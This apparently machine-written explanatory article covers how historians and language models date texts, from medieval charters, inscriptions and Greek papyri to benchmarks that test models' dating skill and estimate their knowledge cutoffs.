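A charter found in a library drawer at Brock University in Canada provided a further test. Historians first dated it to the fourteenth century and then to the thirteenth. A doctoral student, Robin Sutherland-Harris, used royal and court records to narrow the date to between 1235 and 1245, and perhaps to between 1238 and 1242. Using only the charter's words, the program estimated 1246, which is within a few years of her dates, though one charter is not much evidence.

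An error of six years may still be too large for some historical questions. Historians have used donations to the Hospitallers, a religious order, to argue that the order became military in response to the fall of Edessa in 1144 and the call for a crusade in 1145. Moving the dates of a few charters by six years could put the change before its supposed cause. The project's goal is to date charters to within about three years 95% of the time.

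Better calculations alone may not be enough, because some of the training dates could be wrong. Tilahun and colleagues warn that a historian can easily assign a name in a charter, like "William son of Richard", to the wrong generation. The mistake then spreads if other historians use that charter to date other charters.

### Greek and Latin inscriptions

Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) write in *It's High Time* that document dating has since moved from word statistics and hand-written rules towards transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Google DeepMind and its academic partners have built two such systems to date ancient inscriptions, Ithaca for Greek and Aeneas for Latin. Both also restore missing text and estimate where an inscription came from.

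Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, built Ithaca using 78,608 transcribed inscriptions. Ithaca receives each text as both letters and words, since a broken stone may preserve only part of a word. Baledent, Hiebel and Lejeune (2020), in *Dating Ancient texts*, found that letters were more reliable than whole words for dating French documents with errors.

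Ithaca dates an inscription by assigning a probability to each of the 160 decades from 800 BC to AD 800. The training dates have the same form. If historians date an inscription to 300–250 BC, each of those five decades gets 20%, and the network learns to match that distribution.

To measure the error, Assael and colleagues took the mean of Ithaca's distribution and calculated its distance from the historians' range, counting the distance as zero if the mean fell inside the range. The average distance was 29.3 years and the median was 3, so a minority of very poor estimates must account for much of the average. These figures measure agreement with historians, which is easier to achieve when their range is wide. If a mason carved an inscription in 299 BC and historians date it to 300–250 BC, an estimate of 251 BC is 48 years off but counts as having no error.

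For comparison, people who could use only the personal names in the inscriptions were wrong by 144 years on average. Historians normally use much more than names, so this does not show that Ithaca is better than they are at dating. In the study's best-known result, Ithaca's help raised historians' accuracy from 25% to 72%, but the task was restoring missing letters. The researchers did not test whether Ithaca helped historians with dates.

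Many historians had placed a group of Athenian decrees before 446 BC because the letter sigma in them has three strokes instead of four, but more recent work has moved many of them to the 420s. Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees from Ithaca's training data and then used the model to date them. On average, its estimates were 5 years from the newer dates, while the traditional dates were 27 years from them.

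Ithaca's agreement with recent scholarship is good evidence for the later dates. Ithaca works from transcriptions, which don't record how many strokes a sigma has. Its training dates came from scholars, some of whom may have relied on the old rule about sigmas, but that would have pulled its estimates towards the earlier dates. The training dates could still reflect other scholarly assumptions, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

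Aeneas draws on a larger collection of about 176,000 Latin inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), it also retrieves parallels, which are inscriptions with similar wording or background. It can take a photograph as well as the text, but uses the photograph only to estimate where the inscription came from. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025) reports that Aeneas's dates were 13 years from historians' ranges.

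In a study of 60 inscriptions, 23 historians worked first alone and then with help from Aeneas. When they worked alone, their dates were off by about 31 years, according to Technology Magazine's *Meet Aeneas, Google DeepMind's AI For Decoding Ancient Texts*. The historians found the parallels from Aeneas useful starting points in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. Historians with Aeneas were better at restoring text and identifying the place than historians or Aeneas alone. The researchers don't claim the same for dating, and the rise in confidence doesn't show that the dates improved.

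A distribution over dates is most useful when scholars disagree. For the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, Aeneas produced a distribution with a small peak at about 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. The peaks match the two main theories about when Augustus composed it, as the historian Alison Cooley observes in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity*. The mean of such a distribution could fall between the peaks, in years that neither theory supports, so it is important to check the distribution's shape before reducing it to a single date.

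### Handwriting, provenance and copies

All these programs estimate a date from transcribed words alone. This loses little for many charters, because most survive only as later copies in deed books, but transcribing an original can remove the best clue to its date. The distinctive form of the letter *e*, for example, helps to date Milton's manuscript of "Lycidas", but it disappears when someone types out the poem.

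A transcription also omits marks that nobody has managed to read. One of the Athenian decrees with a three-stroke sigma concerns an alliance with the city of Egesta, and historians had dated it to 458 BC. In 1990, researchers used enhanced photographs and laser scans of the stone to support a date of 418 BC.

Ithaca's input also leaves out provenance, the record of where a document comes from and who has owned it. Suppose two inscriptions have identical wording, but archaeologists found one beneath the floor of a building from 200 BC. They would know that this one was older than the floor, but Ithaca would give both the same date. Some of Ithaca's training dates rely on evidence of this kind, but the network can learn from that evidence only where it corresponds to differences in wording.

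A program that receives only the words also cannot be sure whether they come from an original, a faithful copy or a revised copy. Tilahun and colleagues note that scribes sometimes modernised a charter's language when they copied it, which would make the text look newer, whereas a forger's borrowed phrases would make it look older.

If a charter from 1150 contains a clause added in 1250, multiplying the rates of all its phrases could give a date near 1200, when no part of it was written. Dating each passage separately might reveal the addition, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using their method on the chapters and paragraphs of books. But a clause may contain only twenty words, so its estimated date would be much less certain than the whole charter's.

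## Testing how well language models date texts

Unlike a program that counts words, a language model may have been trained on the text it is asked to date. Given a page of *Pride and Prejudice*, it could estimate the date from Jane Austen's vocabulary, or it could recognise the novel and recall that it was published in 1813. Recall is no help with an unpublished letter in an archive, so a good test has to separate recall from inference.

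In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) measured how much recognizing a book helps a language model date it. They took short passages from 571 works of fiction, hid the only name in each passage, and asked GPT-4 to supply it. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right, because the passages contain almost no clue to the name. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a random 250-word passage from each book and asked when the book was first published. Its mean error was 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least.

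Wording alone rarely dates a novel to within a year, so GPT-4 must have achieved the average error of 0.6 years mostly by recognizing the books. The average error of 14.5 years is a much better guide to how it would have done with an unknown manuscript. A test that mixed the two groups equally would have given an average error of about 7.5 years, which is far from the result for either group.

### Building a fair test

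A test first needs texts whose creation dates rest on good evidence, and library catalogues can give the wrong date. In *Filling the Temporal Void*, Momen, Schaaf and Mehler (2025) looked up a short story that a magazine printed in 1951. The only record they found in WorldCat, a catalogue shared by many libraries, gave 2021, the year Project Gutenberg, a free online library, released its copy. Even a correct publication date can be years later than composition. Austen wrote the first version of *Pride and Prejudice* in the 1790s, but the novel was published in 1813. It is also best to leave out texts that scholars have dated by their style, because the test could then be circular.

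Next, the tester removes explicit dates, such as those on title pages and in letter headings. Years in the body of a text are harder, because they can be legitimate evidence, as in the article about the planetarium that was due to open in 2000. The tester can run each text twice, once with its real years and once with false ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) describes a similar check for detecting AI-written text. The researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, and the models' verdicts stayed the same. In a dating test, an estimate that followed the false year would show that the model was relying on the printed number.

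If the tester trains a program on dated texts or puts dated examples in the prompt, the test texts must come from other works and authors. Otherwise the program can learn that one novelist's favourite phrase means the 1870s. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Chronologic* when they trained a small neural network to date English prose from 1700 to the 2020s. They also took exactly 2,000 passages from each decade so that the network could not do well just by favouring the decades with the most books.

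Only the developer of a commercial model can split its pre-training data in this way, so outside testers have to choose texts the model is unlikely to know and then check whether it knows them. For a separate test of how well models write in the style of the past, Underwood and colleagues excluded well-known authors. They then blanked out 60 invented or obscure names in passages from 16 of the chosen books and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts, so they had probably not memorized those books word for word, although a model might still identify a memoir from the events in it.

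A model cannot recognize a text written after its training data end. The detection study used 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every model it tested. In a dating test, however, the model has no examples of the names and phrases of those months, so at best it can spread most of its probability widely over dates after its data end. The tester should report these results separately. A newly transcribed letter from 1850 is more useful for testing historical dating without recognition, because the training data include similar language but not the letter itself.

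The prompt may also contain a date that the tester never typed. Before a conversation reaches a model, software formats it with a template, and some templates insert the current date. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template for Meta's Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another date. Since a stated date can affect a model's answers, the tester should use the same date in every run and report it.

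### Scoring the answers

Exact-bin accuracy is the share of texts that a model puts in the right bin, such as the right decade or century. It is easy to understand but ignores how far off a wrong answer is. If a text is from 1851, "1840s" counts as no better than "1540s". Accuracy also rises as the bins get wider, so a figure of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing the bin width. When some periods have many more texts than others, researchers often report macro-F1, which is the average of a separate score for each period and so gives rare periods as much weight as common ones. Each period's score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses texts from that period and when it assigns other texts to it.

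The mean error in years reflects how far off each estimate is, but a few very bad estimates can dominate it, so it helps to report the median too. Both need a baseline, such as the error from giving every text the median date of the training set, because an error of 20 years is good for a collection that covers a thousand years but poor for one that covers fifty.

If a model gives a range of dates for each text, testers can measure interval coverage, the share of texts whose true date falls inside the range. When a model states 80% confidence in its ranges, about 80% of them should contain the true date. A range of 1500 to 2000 would contain nearly every date in many collections, so coverage is informative only when considered with the width of the ranges.

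The ranked probability score judges a whole probability distribution over ordered bins. For each bin, the tester adds up the probability that the forecast gives to that bin and all earlier ones. The tester then subtracts 1 if the true date is in that bin or an earlier one, and 0 if it is later. The score is the sum of the squares of these differences:

score = sum over bins of (cumulative forecast − cumulative truth)²

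For the magazine article containing "wireless" and "aeroplane", forecast A treats the words as two independent clues and gives 5% to the 1900s, 79% to the 1920s and 16% to the 1940s. Forecast B treats them as one clue and gives 10%, 60% and 30%. The cumulative forecasts are 0.05, 0.84 and 1 for A, and 0.10, 0.70 and 1 for B. The last bin never adds anything, because both cumulative values are always 1 there.

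| True decade | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 0.05² + (0.84 − 1)² = 0.03 | 0.10² + (0.70 − 1)² = 0.10 |
| 1940s | 0.05² + 0.84² = 0.71 | 0.10² + 0.70² = 0.50 |

Lower scores are better. A scores 0.07 better than B if the article is from the 1920s but 0.21 worse if it is from the 1940s, so confident errors carry a large penalty. Suppose that articles like this one come from the three decades 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. B would then average 0.30 over many articles and A 0.32, even though both make the same best guess. A forecaster can't lower its expected score by claiming more confidence than the evidence supports.

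The continuous version of this score covers every point on the timeline instead of separate bins, and gives a result in years. If a forecast puts all its probability on one year, the score is the error in years. The network that Underwood and colleagues trained scored 16.7 years on short passages from 1831 to 1930 by authors it had not seen. This score is a useful benchmark for how much the wording of a short passage reveals about its date when a model cannot recognize the passage.

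### Recalling or reading a date

Researchers can test only whether a model recalls a work's date by withholding the text. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, needed dates for Project Gutenberg books so that they could train small models on separate historical periods. To check whether existing models could supply the dates, they gave the models only the title and author for each of 1,054 works and asked when it was written.

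| Model | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% |

GPT-4o usually either recalled the correct date or missed it by more than ten years. Estimating dates from wording would produce more near misses. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o because the researchers rechecked the dates of the works it got wrong and accepted either the old or the new date, but did not do the same for works that only the other two models missed.

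Momen and colleagues found much weaker recall when they tried to date 72,103 Project Gutenberg books, whose records usually give only the date of release on the website. They tested their methods on 7,168 books for which the site had recently added the original publication year. Given just the title and author, three small open models named the exact year for 9% to 10% of the books. The median error on the rest was between 11 and 14 years. The models were smaller than those in the other study, the scoring was stricter and many of the books were probably more obscure, but it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the weaker recall. The researchers had told the models not to answer if they were unsure, but one, Mistral Nemo, still gave a year for 99% of the books.

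The results improved greatly when the researchers added text from the book itself. With the first and last 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Google's Gemma 2 named the exact year for 84% of the books, and its median error on the rest was 6 years. But for 83% of the books, the year it gave appeared in that text, so it was mostly finding a printed date rather than recalling the year or inferring it from the language.

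This is a good method for a librarian. Gemma 2 put 95% of the books in the right third of a century, compared with only 63% when using the midpoint of the author's life. A model several times larger did no better, and neither detailed instructions nor the author's birth and death dates improved the results. The method would be much less useful for a manuscript with no title page.

Editions and translations complicate these results. Momen and colleagues defined a work's date as its earliest publication, which was 1831 for a collection of Gogol's stories. The German translation on Project Gutenberg is from 1910. A model that dated the translation to 1910 would be off by 79 years under this definition, even though it had dated the German wording correctly.

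### Dating extracts from historical collections

Raihan and Zampieri (2026), in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, gave models the words of a text and asked them to choose its period. They used three collections:

- Colonia contains Portuguese texts from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, and the model chooses among five centuries.
- CLMET contains British English from 1710 to 1920, in three periods of 70 years.
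- DTE contains short English extracts from 1700 to 2010. The paper's overview gives about four periods for this collection, but its sample prompt lists sixteen, so it is hard to know how difficult the task was.

The researchers tested three commercial models and four small open ones, using extracts of 10, 50 and 100 tokens. Each model received instructions and an extract, either without examples (zero-shot) or with five dated examples (few-shot). The researchers then fine-tuned the open models on dated texts from each collection. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, using only weighted word counts.

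The table gives macro-F1 for extracts of 100 tokens. Each cell shows the zero-shot score, followed by the few-shot score and, for the open models, the score after fine-tuning.

| Model | Colonia | CLMET | DTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.76, 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71, 0.96 | 0.78, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.78 | 0.79, 0.86 |
| Llama 3 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.61 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.32, 0.49, 0.66 |
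| Gemma 2 | 0.36, 0.51, 0.73 | 0.34, 0.53, 0.75 | 0.31, 0.52, 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.34, 0.49, 0.72 | 0.35, 0.46, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.48, 0.76 |
| Nemotron | 0.33, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.31, 0.49, 0.67 | 0.29, 0.44, 0.71 |
| Support vector machine (trained) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Without examples, the commercial models did about as well as the word-counting classifier. With five examples, they usually did much better than the classifier, perhaps partly because the examples showed them what the categories looked like. The small open models were close to guessing on CLMET, where random answers would score about 0.33 if the periods were equally common. Fine-tuning more than doubled most of their zero-shot scores, but the models still only roughly matched the word-counting classifier.

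The length of the extract made a large difference. With 10 tokens, the best score from a commercial model was 0.58 on CLMET and 0.52 on DTE, while the support vector machine scored 0.70 and 0.71. A short extract may contain only one or two words that help date it, and a classifier trained on the same collection has learned which words those are.

In this test, a model can either infer a text's date or recall the text from training. The collections come largely from public sources such as Project Gutenberg, which developers often use for training, and Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the texts. They also took the extracts from the beginnings of texts, which are often the most quoted parts. Their sample question for CLMET uses the famous opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. But old Portuguese spellings such as *annos* and *hum* are strong clues to the century,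 so a model could do well on Colonia without recognising any of the texts. The study didn't compare familiar texts with unfamiliar ones, so its scores don't measure how much inference and recall each contributed.

All seven models are from 2024. More recent models have a much better grasp of period style, judging by how they write. Underwood and colleagues asked models to answer questions as a writer from a given year between 1831 and 1930 would, then used their small network to date the answers. On average, the network dated GPT-4o's answers 79 years too late, and those of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, only four years too late. GPT-4o was already good at choosing the right century for Portuguese texts, so writing in a period's style seems harder than recognising it. A 2026 model would probably beat the 2024 scores on the same three collections, but some of the improvement could come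 from better recall of the texts.

### Dating Greek papyri

In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) come closer to testing inference alone. They asked how accurately software must read the handwriting on Greek papyri before scholars can use the transcriptions to sort and date the papyri. They trained four small models on transcriptions of 43,803 dated documents, such as letters and receipts, from the fourth century BC to the ninth century AD. They made sure that no papyrus in the test set, or near copy of its text, was also in the training set.

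Giving every document the median date produced a mean error of 184 years on 4,681 test documents. The best model, a simple classifier that used short sequences of letters, reduced this to 55 years. It chose the right century for 68% of the documents, compared with about 29% for always choosing the most common century. A larger and more modern model, a transformer, had a mean error of 72 years.

The models dated the documents from evidence in the text, and there is little chance that they recalled any of them. But that evidence can include a written date, because the transcriptions keep every surviving letter, including any formula in which a clerk gave the year of an emperor's reign. Scholars have dated 43% of the test documents to an exact year, presumably often from such formulas. The models could therefore do worse on undated papyri than they did overall. They did worse on short fragments,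 with an error of 80 years for those with fewer than 100 letters. When the researchers introduced errors into 20% of the letters, the best model's mean error rose from 55 to 97 years.

The dates used for training and scoring are also uncertain. If a papyrus has no exact date, editors usually assign it to a century or part of one, based on the handwriting and contents. Repushko and Chepel used the midpoint of the editors' range as the right answer. If someone wrote a letter in AD 195 and editors dated it to the second century, the right answer becomes about 150, so a prediction of 190 is scored as 40 years off when it is really 5 years off. The researchers point out that a model trained on these dates learns to reproduce the editors' judgement, including their century boundaries.

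### How dating goes wrong

An average error can hide several different failures. Related evidence suggests that large language models will show most of these failures when asked to date a text, but the studies above have not measured them directly.

| Failure | How it shows in the results | Measured or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Dating the subject instead of the writing | Historical novels get dates close to the period in which they are set | Expected |
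| Deception by pastiche | Imitations get the date of the style they imitate | Measured in small trained models, expected in large ones |
| Deception by quotation | Adding an old quotation makes the estimate earlier | Expected |
| Clustering on round years | Many more estimates than true dates fall on years like 1850 and 1900 | Expected |
| Pull towards well-represented periods | Texts from thinly covered periods get dates too close to well-covered ones | Measured in a word-counting program and in models' imitations, expected when large models date texts |

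Even if a prompt clearly asks for the date of writing, a model may give too much weight to the names and events in a text. A tester could check for this with accounts of the Battle of Waterloo written in 1820, 1900 and 1990. If the model gives all three similar dates, it is dating the battle rather than the writing.

Raihan and Zampieri had the three commercial models write new texts in the style of each period. The fine-tuned open models assigned these to the imitated period about as well as they had dated genuine texts, with scores from 0.55 to 0.84. This is weak evidence that the imitations could pass as genuine, because the choices for Colonia and CLMET didn't include the twenty-first century, so the models could not have given the true date.

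The network trained by Underwood and colleagues had bins running to 2040, so it could have dated GPT-6 Astra's imitations as recent. Instead, it gave them almost the same range of dates as genuine prose from the target years. The researchers trained a second network to tell genuine historical prose from imitations, and it was right 88% of the time. The imitations therefore contained clues to their origin, such as too many *thees* and *thous*, that the dating network had not learned to use. Quotation needs a separate test, such as adding a paragraph from 1850, in quotation marks, to an article from 1990. The estimate should stay at about 1990.

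A preference for round years does little harm if it only moves an estimate from 1848 to 1850, but it does more if a model answers "1900" whenever the date is uncertain, because the seemingly precise answer hides the uncertainty. The estimates of a model trained on the papyri might instead cluster around years like 150 and 250, the midpoints of the centuries that editors use.

A model should lean somewhat towards common periods, because they have a higher prior probability. This becomes an error when the mix of periods in the model's training data differs from the mix in the archive. Talkie-1930, a model trained only on text from before 1931, shows the likely effect. After its developers trained it to follow instructions, its imitations still sounded about 13 years too modern on average. Underwood and colleagues suggest this is because publishers produced more books in the later decades that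 its training data cover. In the papyrus study, 29% of the test documents are from the second century AD, so a model that leaned towards that century could still score well on average. Reporting the error for each century separately would reveal the problem.

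## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A model's training data often covers the most recent months thinly, so the model's knowledge may fade out instead of stopping on one date. The right cutoff date therefore depends on the purpose. A user who wants tax advice needs to know the last month that the data covers well. A researcher testing whether the model can predict share prices needs to know the first month that the data doesn't cover at all, because the model might have memorized earlier prices. These two dates can be half a year apart for the same model.

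The wording of a question can also change the answer. In 2025 Vietnam merged many of its local administrative units. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested what models knew of the change without letting them search. When asked about merged units with no date in the question, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. Most of the models that had learned of the reform still gave the old answer by default. A tester would therefore conclude that these models' knowledge ended after the reform if the question named it, but before the reform if it didn't.

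### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask a model for its cutoff, but the model has no record of its own training. It may repeat a date that its developer taught it in fine-tuning, or an older model's date that appeared in its training data. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, fine-tuning is also where models learn which year to give as the current one.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the training cutoffs that models gave with their knowledge of news events. Five models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI gave October 2023, which is the stated cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but four of them had knowledge of events well into 2024. All five probably learned the date from web pages about GPT-4o or from text it generated, though the researchers did not trace the source. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which is the cutoff of the much older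 GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states for gpt-oss-120b.

All four of Meta's Llama models in the test gave exactly the knowledge cutoff that Meta states, but this shows only that they had learned the date. Llama 3.1 70B gave December 2023, although its knowledge of the news had largely run out by September.

Models may also misjudge which individual facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore tests GPT-5 and three other large models on dated financial facts, and scores separately whether they get each fact right and whether they claim to know it.

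### Finding the version a model predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a way to avoid questions altogether. Wikipedia's editors revise its pages constantly, so a model that learned mostly from the 2019 version of a page should find that version the easiest to predict. The researchers measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it)]

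N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. The method has four steps.

1. Take about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collect the version of each that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Calculate the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
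3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average. This is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

This definition of an effective cutoff is narrower than "the latest thing the model knows". If a model learned from ten copies of a city's page from 2019 and one from 2023, the method would probably return 2019, even if the model could say who was mayor in 2023.

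Cheng and colleagues tested open models released between 2021 and 2024, so their results describe older models. Three of these, Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, best predicted versions of Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the same month as the copy of Wikipedia in their training data. RedPajama's developers included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's data ran to February 2023 and excluded Wikipedia's own site, yet the model best predicted versions from around January 2020.

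To find out why, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for passages resembling the Wikipedia pages and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. They found two causes.

The first was old text in new web crawls. Most of the models learned largely from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages gathered in repeated crawls. A 2023 crawl can contain Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, including copies on other websites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023.

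The second was imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers' software for deleting repeated text can miss copies with trivial differences. Two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty differed only in their footnote numbers, and two on the actress Natalie Portman only in their spacing. RedPajama's data contained ten identical copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler. Each remaining copy of an old version shifts the model's knowledge further towards that version.

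Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model's knowledge older. The compilers of Pythia's data deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Pythia's developers trained a version without the repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier, because old copies of Wikipedia from the web made up a larger share of its training data.

The evidence for these causes is strong, since the counts of old versions in the training data were generally highest where perplexity was lowest. The problem persisted in later models. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five models with data up to December 2023, the best-predicted versions were 37 to 63 months older than that date. The collection of pages stops in April 2023, which explains only eight months of the gap. The switch in verb tense from past to future was closer to the real cutoffs of the base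 models they tested.

Calculating perplexity requires the probability that a model assigned to each token of a chosen text. Most commercial developers do not provide these probabilities, so outsiders usually have to test these developers' models with questions.

### Questions about dated events

To build LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from them. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 (about seven per week) whose answers nobody could reliably have known before the news came out. For example, they kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the festival is always on 5 May.

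Each tested model must answer briefly or write that it doesn't know. A second language model compares the reply with the correct answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average changes. It compares different ways of cutting the sequence into segments:

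cost = total misfit within the segments + penalty × number of cuts

Misfit measures how far the scores lie from their segment's average. If a model averages 1.6 points until November and 0.1 afterwards, a cut in November reduces misfit by more than the penalty for adding it. The algorithm chooses the set of cuts with the lowest total of misfit and penalties, so nobody has to choose the number of cuts in advance.

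Pęzik and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard, which includes some newer models and has questions up to October 2025. The last three rows of the table come from the leaderboard.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
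| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | not given | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | not given | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | not given | August 2022, January 2025 |

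For six of these models, the last drop is within three months of the stated cutoff. It is ten months before the stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b and seven months before it for Claude Opus 4.5.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drops may mark separate phases of training. But models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, and those companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase in the same month. The companies may share a source of web text that supplied less material from around then, or the later questions may be about more obscure events. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which do well on nearly everything before their cutoffs, show no drop in 2023.

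A low score can also mean that a model is refusing to answer, since developers may train models to decline questions about events after a certain date. On events after each model's last drop in score, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions and gpt-oss-120b only 32%. GPT-4o declined 99% and scored near zero on events after October 2023, so the test can't show whether it knew anything about them.

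*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. That date may apply only to pre-training, and the developer may then fine-tune the model on more recent conversations with users.

### Why the last months are thin

When a government falls, the first reports appear the same day. Analyses, encyclopedia entries, court cases, memoirs and passing mentions in other articles follow over months and years. If the training data end two weeks after the event, they contain only the first reports, and a model usually recalls a fact less well when fewer documents mention it.

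Suppose a model's training data run to the end of December 2025, and it knows about 80% of notable events from the first half of that year. The figures for the second half are invented.

| Month of event | July | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events known | 78% | 74% | 66% | 52% | 30% | 8% |

If each month had 100 notable events, the model's knowledge covers 308 from these six months, but only 38 of them are from November or December. Suppose the model estimates its own cutoff by recalling five of the 308 at random and taking the date of the latest. There is a 52% chance that it would place the end of its data in October or earlier, because none of the five is from November or December. There is an 88% chance that none is from December.

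Checking for specific events doesn't solve the problem. Even with data that cover December, the model would recall only 8% of that month's events. This is *m* in the formula for the argument from silence, so failing to recall one December event is almost no evidence that the data stop earlier. If a model's recall becomes sparse in October, it should therefore place the end of its data at least a month later.

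The monthly scores on the LLMLagBench leaderboard are the most direct evidence that this happens in real models. The table aligns three models' scores by their developers' stated cutoffs. The maximum score is 2.

| Month of event | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months before the stated cutoff | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| 7 months before | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.09 |
| 6 months before | 1.64 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
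| 5 months before | 1.80 | 1.82 | 0.21 |
| 4 months before | 1.86 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 3 months before | 1.46 | 1.71 | 0.14 |
| 2 months before | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 1 month before | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Month of the stated cutoff | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1 month after | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Each score is based on only about 30 questions, so small differences may be chance. But GPT-5's decline continues for half a year, which is too long to be chance. Hard questions don't explain the decline either, because Gemini 3 Pro scored between 1.69 and 1.83 on the events of July to September 2024, where GPT-5 did badly. The same check isn't possible for Claude Opus 4.5, because no model on the leaderboard does well on events after January 2025.

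Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends much more abruptly, so a long fade is not inevitable. The leaderboard is good evidence that knowledge can fade before the stated cutoff, but weak evidence that this happens because people hadn't finished writing about those months. The developer may also have collected less text from them, or trained the model to decline questions about them. To separate these explanations, someone would have to count the documents about each event in an open model's training data, as Cheng and colleagues did for Wikipedia pages.

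### Reliable and training-data cutoffs

A developer that publishes only one cutoff date has to choose between the end of the training data and the end of good coverage. Anthropic publishes both, and its *Models overview* lists them six months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user can check the model's answers about anything after the earlier date, while the later date shows how far its knowledge might extend.

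The company's tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes models as knowing little about "anything rare, recent, or niche". This fits the practice of giving an earlier date for reliable knowledge than for training data, although Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how much a model must know about a month for its knowledge of that month to count as reliable.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap in months |
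|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 0 |

The stated reliable date can still be too late. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.14 on news from May 2025, though refusals may account for some of that. In mid-2025 Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge was most reliable up to March 2025. By the time Pęzik and colleagues tested the model, Anthropic's documentation gave January 2025, which is closer to December 2024, where they found the drop.

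The two dates are the same for the most recent models in the table. Anthropic may have found a way to cover the final month better, or it may now choose the reliable date differently. Without monthly test scores, a user can't tell which.

Training data cutoffs and reliable cutoffs are also easy to confuse. Anthropic's help article on training data gives one date per model and describes each as the date the data run "up until". The date for Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2025, is its training data cutoff, but the date for Claude Sonnet 4.6, August 2025, is its reliable cutoff. The two models therefore appear to be one month apart, though they are six months apart on either measure.

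### Measuring a new model's cutoff

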